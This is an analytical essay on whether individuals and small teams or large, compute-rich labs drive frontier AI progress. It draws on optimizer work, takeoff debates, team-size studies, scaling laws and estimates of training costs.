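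Individuals and small groups have also supplied many of the smaller components of frontier models. Jianlin Su and a few colleagues at a Chinese company devised rotary embeddings, which give a Transformer the position of each word in a text. A Stanford group invented direct preference optimisation, which simplifies training a model on people's choices between answers. Meta used both methods in Llama 3.

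The clearest recent case is Muon, an optimizer (the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of examples). The usual optimizer, Adam, adjusts the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan published in 2024 with help from several collaborators, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix, or grid of numbers. It keeps a running average of recent corrections to the grid, called M. Mathematicians can split any such matrix into

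M = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V contain directions and Σ says how strong each direction is. Usually a few strong directions dominate. Muon replaces M with something close to UVᵀ, which gives all the directions about the same strength, so that the weak ones also affect what the model learns. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

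Jordan developed Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a hobby contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. He reported that it made the record 1.35 times faster. Early in 2025 the Chinese lab Moonshot found in its own tests that Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard optimizer. That summer, less than a year after Muon's use in the speedrun, Moonshot released Kimi K2, one of the world's largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. The model has a trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it with a version of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

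To make Jordan's version work at that size, Moonshot had to add a step that keeps parameters from growing too large, and to rescale the updates for grids of different shapes. In bigger runs, some of the model's internal scores grew out of control, so Moonshot invented a way to limit them. Although one person with a few collaborators could find the method, it took a company with a large cluster to discover how it failed.

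The benefit may also shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer carefully and found that the best Muon-type optimizers were about 1.4 times faster than the standard one for a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. They argue that many published speedups look larger because the older method was badly tuned. Muon also speeds up training but doesn't give a model any new kind of ability. Its adoption is good evidence that labs will use an outsider's idea, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can make the decisive advance.

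### What one person can train

When the NanoGPT speedrun started in 2024, the time to beat was 45 minutes. By late 2025, contestants had cut it to less than three minutes. At $24 an hour, a typical rental price for eight H100s at the time, a run that fast cost about $1.20, so someone with $100 could try more than eighty variations.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, released nanochat in October 2025. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of building a chatbot, from preparing text to running a chat window. Early in 2026 he put the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 at about $73, for three hours on eight H100s. By his estimate, OpenAI's original had cost about $43,000 in 2019, nearly 600 times as much. One person can now also direct AI agents that run such experiments unattended.

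The falling price of training a model like GPT-2 supports the small-team view in one respect, since it is now very cheap to test any idea that shows its value in a small model. But GPT-2 was seven years old by the time the price fell this far, and nobody would pay to use a model that weak. Much of the saving also came from better chips and from methods that thousands of other people had developed. The falling price shows how quickly an individual can reproduce earlier frontier work, which is easier than making the next advance.

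### Whether the missing piece is an idea, and a short one

Several readers of *Foom and Doom 1* doubted the argument from the cortex. One pointed out that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, "if that's even a thing". Another thought machine learning researchers might already have found most of it without recognising it. This reader noted that several rivals to the Transformer perform about as well but not much better, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Someone else replied that all these designs might share the same limitation, as Byrnes would say.

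One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody should have found the algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he names exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the problem to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, whose proof could be elegant and still take a very long time to find. These examples show that an important idea could have been neglected, but they do little to show that this is likely in AI, which has thousands of well-paid researchers, as suitcase design never did.

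The cortex is better evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists than that the algorithm is short. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each storing up to two bits, so it can hold up to about 775 megabytes. A program of 50,000 lines with 40 characters each is 2 megabytes. Most of the genome has nothing to do with how the brain learns, so the real instructions are probably much smaller than the genome's limit, but that limit would allow a program hundreds of times longer than the one Carmack expects. One reader also suspected that cells construct parts of the algorithm as the brain develops, so the genes alone don't describe it.

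Even if Carmack's guess about the program's length is right, it may not favour a lone programmer, because the programs for language models are already short. Karpathy's earlier project, nanoGPT, defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. With different settings, the same code describes a model the size of GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train. The code specifies the training procedure, but what the model learns is stored in billions of parameters, and somebody has to pay for the computation that sets them.

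One writer who replied to Byrnes at length thinks a 30-page guide could convey most of what makes modern language models work. Even so, it took researchers many years to get there, and they spent most of that time finding out what such a guide should contain.

### Whether small tests are enough

A researcher with eight chips can test whether a new design beats the Transformer at equal compute, as *Compute Multipliers* (2023) recommends, but only at a small size. A design that wins at that size may lose in a larger run.

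Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took small models, removed important innovations from that period and measured how much efficiency the models lost. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten, and they estimated from other papers that those they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. Together these account for a factor of less than 100, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

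MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that some improvements are worth more the more compute you use, and its main example is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. It attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to such improvements, and suggests that growing compute, more than a long series of small inventions, may be behind what looks like algorithmic progress.

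According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time, about an eleventh of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1, and the methods that improved V3 most are most effective at large scale. Even this model, known for using little compute, would have taken 318 years to train on a single chip. Someone testing the same methods on a small model might have thought them hardly worth using.

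These findings weaken the case that a small team can succeed by collecting dozens of minor improvements, since each is worth little at the model size such a team can afford. They do less to weaken the case for one big discovery. If a single design change accounts for most of the gain, then the Transformer paper, with eight authors and eight GPUs, contributed more than a great many later papers. But its authors could not have seen the design's full value in 2017, because it became clear only after others had spent far more on compute.

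In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) finds the popular account, in which many improvements add up to large efficiency gains every year, somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which he doesn't expect a brain-like algorithm to share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives him a little support, since it treats the role of scale as weak evidence against projecting past progress forward. But his argument assumes that a brain-like algorithm will need little compute, which is the point in dispute.

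The reply to Byrnes argues that even a very efficient algorithm would probably first succeed on a large cluster, because early versions of most technologies are poor and a company with many chips can compensate by using more of them. On this view, somebody with a large cluster automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers might also combine an early version of the algorithm with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

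Byrnes answers that the new approach would need to have a specific problem that takes hundreds of person-years to fix but still lets it do impressive things, and he can't think of one. The reply suggests that the problem could be efficiency. The first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain does, and closing that gap would take time. The reply also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Its writer estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. By that estimate, a team that reached human level on ten H100s would need the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 of them, or much more time.

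Neither side has a working brain-like algorithm to measure. The history of language models favours the critics, because the best methods for building them have usually needed further work and far more chips before they changed what a frontier model could do, though Byrnes can fairly say that this is the history of one approach.

### How likely an extreme version is

One early commenter on Byrnes's essay put the probability of this scenario at roughly 3%. The commenter appears to be Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, because he links to Greenblatt's post on the returns to compute, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), as his own.

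The 3% estimate covers only the case in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger and better-funded group has created powerful AI. It also assumes that other developers aren't deliberately holding back, for example because of regulation. Greenblatt called the number unstable and said he would go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of respect for people who find the scenario more plausible.

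Part of his doubt came from the money that has gone into AI. If a small group were going to succeed suddenly, there would be no particular reason to expect huge investment and useful products beforehand, whereas gradual progress would make both likely. He thought this evidence favoured the gradual view by about two to one. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should therefore give the sudden one about a one in three chance, while someone already very confident in it would hardly need to change their estimate.

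Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance that a new approach or a burst of better algorithms would produce a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. That jump could come from a large lab as easily as from a small team. His 3% estimate doesn't measure the likelihood of Carmack's version, in which one person finds the insight and a large group with thousands of chips turns it into an AGI, because that version is much less demanding than the scenario Greenblatt was estimating.

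## The view that progress is the sum of many people's work

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubts that any single insight could matter as much as people like Carmack hope. He expects AGI to come from a vast number of small improvements that many organisations make and copy from each other. He argued for this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, as part of a debate with Yudkowsky that makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

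### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team had an excellent chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its inventions don't seem to have made it very productive, even at inventing. Hanson thought useful tools need "thousands of small insights" in addition to a few key ideas, which he didn't think Engelbart had missed. He thought the small insights usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

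Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team failed because its tools did too little to improve the minds of the people using them, whereas an AI could work on its own intelligence. One team's failure can't settle whether he was right, but Hanson also gave a more general argument about what affects how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. He said leads tend to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many minor ones. They also shrink when competitors can see what the others are doing, follow the same standards or buy from each other.

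A simple calculation shows how much the size of the steps matters. Suppose each lab finds 100 improvements a year on average, and each improvement makes its models 1% better. Over the year, a lab with average luck improves by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7.

Suppose labs find 100 improvements a year on average, each worth 1%, and differ only in luck. The typical random variation in such a count is the square root of the average, so a fairly lucky lab finds about ten more improvements than average and ends the year about 10% ahead. If labs instead find one improvement a year on average, worth a factor of 2.7, the same degree of luck means one extra discovery, which puts the lab ahead by a factor of 2.7.

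Small steps therefore make a lucky breakaway unlikely, even if labs don't copy each other, but they don't prevent a lead that comes from size. A lab that regularly finds 150 improvements a year while its rivals find 100 will be about 64% ahead after one year if it can keep them secret. Hanson's argument is much stronger against a breakaway by a group of ten than against one by a company with thousands of researchers.

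Hanson doubted that secrecy would help a small group. In a 2014 response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he asked how one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. A project that hides its improvements stops others from building on them, but it also gives up the income from selling them. He compared the idea of a lone project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging it by himself.

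But AI may differ from industry, because a better learning algorithm could help with almost every task at once. According to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson answered that innovations usually give a firm an advantage only within its own industry, and that intelligence is probably fragmented in the same way. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his similar view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

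This part of Hanson's case has held up poorly. In 2008 he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, and he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. A reader of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) pointed out that he had also expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models used ordinary writing first, and the same basic network design now handles text, images and sound.

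Hanson's conclusion about leads has held up better than his reasons for it. In *Foom Update*, he noted that the best of the new large models were not much better than the second and third best, though he considered this weak evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in about a hundred small ways, not a few large ones. Some readers of the debate think this overstates the importance of the small improvements, and that the main difference was more compute and the engineering needed to use it.

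By 2023 Hanson put the probability of a sudden takeover by one project's AI at much less than 1%. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he reasoned that such a takeover would require a technology that advanced in a very large jump, improved abilities broadly, and stayed secret within one project for a long time. He considered each of these rare and the combination rarer still. But the Transformer had the first two properties to some extent, and although Google published it, a lab that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret.

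### Christiano's crowded fields

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that intelligence is a collection of separate tools. He thinks a field with few people can make sudden jumps because nobody has tried the obvious things yet. Once many people join, they quickly use up the easy improvements and progress becomes smoother. He expects the field that produces AGI to be very crowded by the time it does, because many people will work on anything worth a lot of money. He guessed that for algorithms people care about, big jumps provide about 10% of the progress, counting each doubling of performance equally.

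He accepts that new approaches can overtake old ones, but he says they usually start out worse. Cars, for example, were poor substitutes for horses for years. If the stakes are high, people notice how fast the new approach is improving and invest in it before it takes the lead. On this account, a small team can start the approach that leads to AGI, but the team will have grown large by the time it gets there.

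In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a new program that learned old Atari games from about two hours of play. By one outside estimate, MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed four times as much. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if real, might refute Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so he did not find another factor of four very surprising, especially on a problem that few people were working on.

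Yudkowsky replied that in that case, AGI could also come from a line of research that few people were working on. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

Yudkowsky also complained that he couldn't find a future event about which Christiano's view made a strong prediction. A reader of the exchange explained that what the view predicts depends on how the field is defined. When a start-up beats large companies, which was Yudkowsky's example, the outcome seems to contradict Christiano if the field is "software", which was crowded, but not if it is the particular problem the start-up solved, which perhaps nobody else was working on. The Wright brothers entered a fairly crowded field if it includes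 balloons and airships, but an almost empty one if it includes only heavier-than-air aircraft. If ten people built an AGI with a method nobody had heard of, a defender of Christiano could still say afterwards that the method was an uncrowded field.

One defense of the view that progress is the sum of many people's work is that it predicts jumps in narrow fields, which should average out in broad ones. But the average may hide the most important changes, because a few innovations have far more impact than the rest. The atomic bomb, for example, was one project in one branch of weapons research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a different historical comparison.

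The objection works well against explanations made after the event but is weaker against a forecast that names the field in advance. Christiano repeatedly offered to make such forecasts about AI and bet on them.

### Individual influence in absolute and relative terms

Christiano made several predictions in 2022, in a comment under Jotto999's post. He was replying to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared. Habryka had argued that in software, teams of about ten often outperform organisations of more than a thousand, and that such small teams would keep pushing AI forward. Christiano expected compute budgets and teams to keep growing over roughly the next five years, and cleverness to contribute less and less. He expected the influence of individual researchers to grow in absolute terms but continue to shrink in relative terms.

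Both halves of that last forecast can be true, because a person's influence is their share of a project multiplied by the project's effect on the world. Anthropic grew from about 300 employees in 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026, so an equal share of the company shrank by a factor of nearly 18. If the company's effect on the world grew by more than that, the average employee gained influence even though their share shrank. Nobody has a good measure of that effect, but someone who improves a model with many millions of users now plausibly affects more people than someone who improved a research prototype in 2020.

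Ten months after Christiano's comment, Zack Davis, another forum member, counted 290 contributors in OpenAI's credits for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his position and said he had already become less confident in it. He still thought there would be many small groups less than a year behind the frontier.

### From eight names to three thousand

The list for GPT-4 was long compared with those for earlier models, and Google's have since become much longer.

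| Report | Year | People named | Each person's share, if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 12.5% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 290 | 0.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | More than 3,000 | Less than 0.034% |

The contributions were not equal, and the older lists show roughly who did what. A footnote in the Transformer paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, which lets a model relate every word in a text directly to every other. It credits Noam Shazeer with several parts of the design. Other authors built the first models, tried many variants, or spent long days replacing the team's original code with a better version. The paper describes all eight as equal contributors and lists them in random order.

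The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. Seven built the large models and the systems to train them, and two collected and filtered the training data. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would go on improving, and used their formulas to help choose its size. Many of the others programmed or ran the tests that fill most of the paper.

OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 groups people by the work they did. Its headings cover data, long texts, images, safety, checking that the hardware calculates correctly, and "training run babysitting", which means watching the run and dealing with problems. The list also includes product managers and lawyers, so some of the increase in names since GPT-3 reflects a broader idea of who deserves credit, as well as a product that needed more kinds of work.

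Even a carefully written author list is a poor measure of effort, because someone who worked on a model for two years gets one line, the same as someone who helped for two weeks. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, but Christiano thought the model took fewer than ten people, depending on how much of the shared infrastructure one counts. The difference is like that between headcount and full-time equivalents. Author lists also leave out most of the people who labelled data, designed the chips, wrote the open-source software or published the methods that the model relies on. If Hanson is right about how progress happens, those people account for much of it.

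Author order doesn't help much in identifying individual contributions either. In the Gemini 2.5 report, the first twenty authors' first initials spell "Gemini models can think".

Counting citations instead brings other distortions. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*, the most-cited 1% of some four million researchers received 21% of all citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000. This could be because progress increasingly depends on a few people, or because successful scientists put their names on more joint papers. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* covers a study in which the most-cited scientists published more over time when every author got full credit for each paper, while ordinary scientists joined more and larger collaborations but published slightly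 less. Readers also tend to credit joint work to the author they already know of. Scientific American's *On Authorship Part I* says the sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after the Gospel's line about giving more to those who already have.

### When several people make the same discovery

Historians and sociologists have studied discoveries that two or more people made independently, since this evidence doesn't depend on how colleagues share credit. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such discoveries and inventions, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They concluded that once a culture has the necessary knowledge, inventions become more or less inevitable. In AI, several people separately worked out backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks with many layers, between about 1970 and 1986.

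Merton took this further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had between four and nine. He thought such cases were even more common than they appear, since a scientist who learns that someone else has published first often drops the work. He still considered exceptional scientists important. Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took many other people to match what he did alone. For Merton, a genius was someone who does the work of many lesser talents, each of whom might have made one of the discoveries later.

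The psychologist Dean Simonton argued in 1979 that chance could produce much of this pattern, without anything being inevitable. Suppose that each possible discovery has an average of μ independent discoverers in some period. The probability that exactly k people make it is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ ÷ k!.

Under this formula, the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two equals μ ÷ 3. Merton's figures give 51 ÷ 179, so μ is about 0.85. At that average, nobody would have made 43% of the possible discoveries in the period, and 63% of the discoveries people did make would have had only one discoverer. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with most discoveries depending on one person or team, at least for a while.

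The formula doesn't fit Merton's data very well. It predicts about two discoveries with five or more discoverers, but his data had 17, so some discoveries were evidently much more likely than others. These lists also include cases where people made the same discovery several years apart. A five-year delay may not matter much in a history of mathematics, but it would matter a great deal to companies racing to build AGI.

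Independent discovery is hard to identify in today's AI industry because news travels quickly. In the same week of January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods for using trial and error to train models to reason step by step. Both companies already knew this could work because OpenAI had shown such a model the previous September, though it had not explained the training in detail. Hanson expected leaks like this to keep leads small.

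### What large and small teams produce

In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams also increasingly wrote the most influential work. By the end of the period, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Teams have more people to publicise and cite their own papers, but the advantage remained when the researchers removed self-citations.

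A high citation count doesn't reveal whether a paper started something new or improved on something old. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate the two in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), which covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. For each paper they looked at later work and counted how many papers cited only that paper (F), how many cited both it and something from its list of references (B), and how many cited only those references (R). Its disruption score is

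D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R).

A score near 1 means that later researchers cited the paper but not its predecessors, while a score near −1 means that they cited both. For example, if F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, D is 0.3.

Larger teams had lower disruption scores. Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but solo papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% by disruption. Most of the difference remained when Wu and his colleagues compared the same people working in smaller and larger teams, so the reason can't just be that original scientists prefer to work alone.

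Important work can score low. A Nobel-winning experiment that produced Bose-Einstein condensation, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s, scored −0.58 because people who cited it usually also cited earlier work on the subject.

Later critics found that the score also depends on how scientists write references. In the example above, suppose later papers list more references, and four of the ten that cited only the new paper now also cite one of its predecessors. F falls to 6 and B rises to 8, so D drops from 0.3 to −0.1 although nothing about the discovery has changed. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli called this citation inflation. When they allowed for it, the link between larger teams and lower disruption was very small, and it reversed for teams of eight or more. A group led by Vincent Holst showed that a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically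 gets the highest possible score if anyone cites it. They were criticizing a different study, which had claimed that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive, but both studies used the measure that has this flaw.

The evidence that teams have grown is therefore much stronger than the evidence that small teams are especially original. The Transformer and GPT-4 fit the idea that small teams start things and large ones develop them, but it would be easy to pick examples that don't. These studies also mostly cover ordinary scientific teams, and they provide little evidence about whether a lab needs 300 people or 3,000.

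### BLOOM and the limits of volunteering

If progress is the sum of many contributions, the contributors may not need to work for the same company. BigScience, a project coordinated by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tested this in 2021 and 2022. It brought together more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries, most of them volunteers. They formed working groups to choose and document the data, compare network designs, write a licence and test the results. They trained BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

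BLOOM showed that a large, loosely organised group could build a model of that size and publish how it did so, but the model was not at the frontier. In a broad, mostly English comparison by Stanford researchers later in 2022, BLOOM did somewhat worse than the original GPT-3, which was then more than two years old. This may be partly because BLOOM's training was spread over so many languages.

The volunteers could do most of their work remotely, but training the model required a supercomputer. The final run used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 117 days, or about 1.08 million chip-hours, on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer near Paris. Public research agencies provided the computing time through a grant worth an estimated €3 million.

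## The view that computing power decides

The thousand volunteers who built BLOOM still needed a state supercomputer to train it. Some people think most progress in AI has come from running general methods on ever more compute, and that whoever can pay for the most compute will therefore lead.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, who later joined Carmack's company. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thinks researchers keep missing this because they plan as if the available compute will stay the same. Building human knowledge into a system helps within the few years a project lasts, but compute keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it eventually performs better.

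His examples follow the same pattern. Most computer-chess researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep learning later beat the statistical methods, using even less human knowledge and more computation. In vision, researchers stopped writing programs to look for edges and simple shapes and let networks learn what to look for.

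The roboticist Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. He thought Sutton's examples were good, but he connected the essay to a fashion among newcomers to AI for adding massive computing power instead of designing a structure that suits the task. The vision example shows that computing power and designed structure are hard to separate. Sutton says that modern vision networks build in only convolution and a few related assumptions. But people designed convolution, which searches for the same pattern everywhere in an image, using what they knew about images.

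Sutton's essay is also mostly about which methods win rather than which organisations do. Its argument rests on the falling price of computation, which helps a graduate student as well as a large company. He wants researchers to look for methods that can discover things for themselves, and somebody has to invent those methods, so his move to a small company is less odd than it seems. The conclusion that the richest lab will lead also requires evidence that spending more at a given moment brings a reliable advantage.

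### What scaling laws predict

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI provided evidence of this in January 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. As long as the model and its data grew together with the compute, the loss L followed

L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Cutting the loss in half takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times.

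The return on extra computing power is poor but predictable. A lab can train a series of cheap models, draw a line through the results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. These estimates made it easier to justify spending millions of dollars, and later billions, on one run. But a lab can't use the same method to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, and customers pay for those abilities.

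The formula also implies that small differences in compute hardly matter. A lab with 10% more compute than its rival gets a loss about 0.5% lower, and a lab with three times as much gets one about 5% lower. The rival could make up that threefold difference with methods that need a third as much compute. The law therefore favours a lab with a hundred times more compute than a university, but it is little help in ranking a few labs with similar amounts.

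Researchers also had to find out how best to use the compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that labs had been training models that were too large on too little text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. People usually summarize the result as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had 1.7. By that rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

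In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens (2026) tried to separate the effect of compute from that of companies' proprietary methods. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Across language models in general, the company that made the model explained 14% to 18% of the differences. In an older estimate, from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, scale accounted for about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models.

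These numbers support the compute view, but they don't compare companies with similar budgets. Compute at the frontier grew by a factor of roughly 5,000 in Mertens's data, so it was almost bound to explain most of the difference between early and late models. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance. If frontier rivals differed by even a tenth of that, or about sixfold, the gap would outweigh a threefold difference in budget. A company's compute also depends partly on its researchers, because investors give more money to companies whose earlier models were good.

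### What GPT-3 cost

GPT-3 is a good example of what compute costs, because OpenAI published the size of the model and the amount of text. It has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and training does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives

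6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The usual figure for the cost, $4.6 million, didn't come from OpenAI. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, calculated it for Lambda, a company that rents out chips. Li took the Nvidia V100, the type of graphics card OpenAI had used, and assumed that it could do 28 trillion operations a second. One card would then need

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (28 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

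or about 355 years. At $1.50 an hour, that is roughly $4.6 million. The calculation is only a way of adding up hours, since one V100 couldn't have trained GPT-3 at all. Storing the parameters at four bytes each takes 700 gigabytes, and the largest card Li considered had 48.

The assumed speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The V100 has special circuits with a peak of 112 trillion operations a second, and Li thought they might run some language models at four times the card's ordinary rate. At that speed, the run would take 178 card-years and cost $2.3 million.

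For today's cost, we can use the formula that Denain and Wu apply to newer models:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per hour.

One H100 running at 30% of its peak would take about 295,000 hours, or 34 years, to train GPT-3. A thousand would take 12 days. Denain and Wu assume that each H100 costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the total at $440,000 to $880,000. Their full range for utilisation, 15% to 35%, widens this to between $380,000 and $1.8 million. Better chips alone have therefore probably made the same run five to ten times cheaper, and nobody would now train GPT-3 so wastefully.

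### What the $4.6 million leaves out

Li's estimate covers a single successful run of the largest model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, all on the same number of tokens. The seven smaller models have about 25 billion parameters in total, so training them would add about 14% to the cost, or $650,000.

It also leaves out all earlier experiments and any failed runs. Failure was a worry. OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, but didn't retrain the model because that would have cost too much.

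The price of the training run also leaves out salaries, a large expense that includes pay for the people who prepared the text. If ten people (slightly more than Christiano's estimate) worked on GPT-3 for a year, and each cost OpenAI $500,000, which is a guess, their pay would have exceeded the price of the run.

The estimate leaves out the cluster, which may be its most important omission. Li used the lowest price available for a three-year reservation. At that price, $4.6 million rents about 118 V100s for three years, so a customer who spent only that much would have had GPT-3 in 2023. OpenAI could finish quickly because Microsoft had built it a machine with 10,000 graphics cards, which could do 355 years of single-card work in 13 days if all of them were available. At an assumed $10,000 each, the cards would have cost $100 million. The price of a run covers only the machine time it used,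 but the barrier for an outsider was getting access to such a machine.

### What labs spend in 2026

Training costs have risen much faster than chips have become cheaper. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the most expensive runs had been growing 2.4 times costlier every year since 2016. They put GPT-4's run at about $40 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's useful life that it took. If that growth continued for three and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a frontier run in autumn 2026 would cost

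$40 million × 2.4^3.5 ≈ $860 million.

Labs rarely publish the cost of a run, so this is hard to check, but total spending provides another rough estimate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). If final runs took 9.6% of that, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, they cost Anthropic about $570 million in six months, spread over several models. OpenAI's 2024 share may not apply to Anthropic in 2026, and the $5.93 billion includes employees' own use of Claude. A single frontier run in 2026 probably costs between a few hundred million dollars and a billion or two.

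The total for all purposes is much larger. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. It calculates that the company's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing is consistent with the third-quarter figure. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, compute expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion of that in the first half, which leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Epoch AI noted in September that OpenAI planned to spend even more, about $50 billion over 2026.

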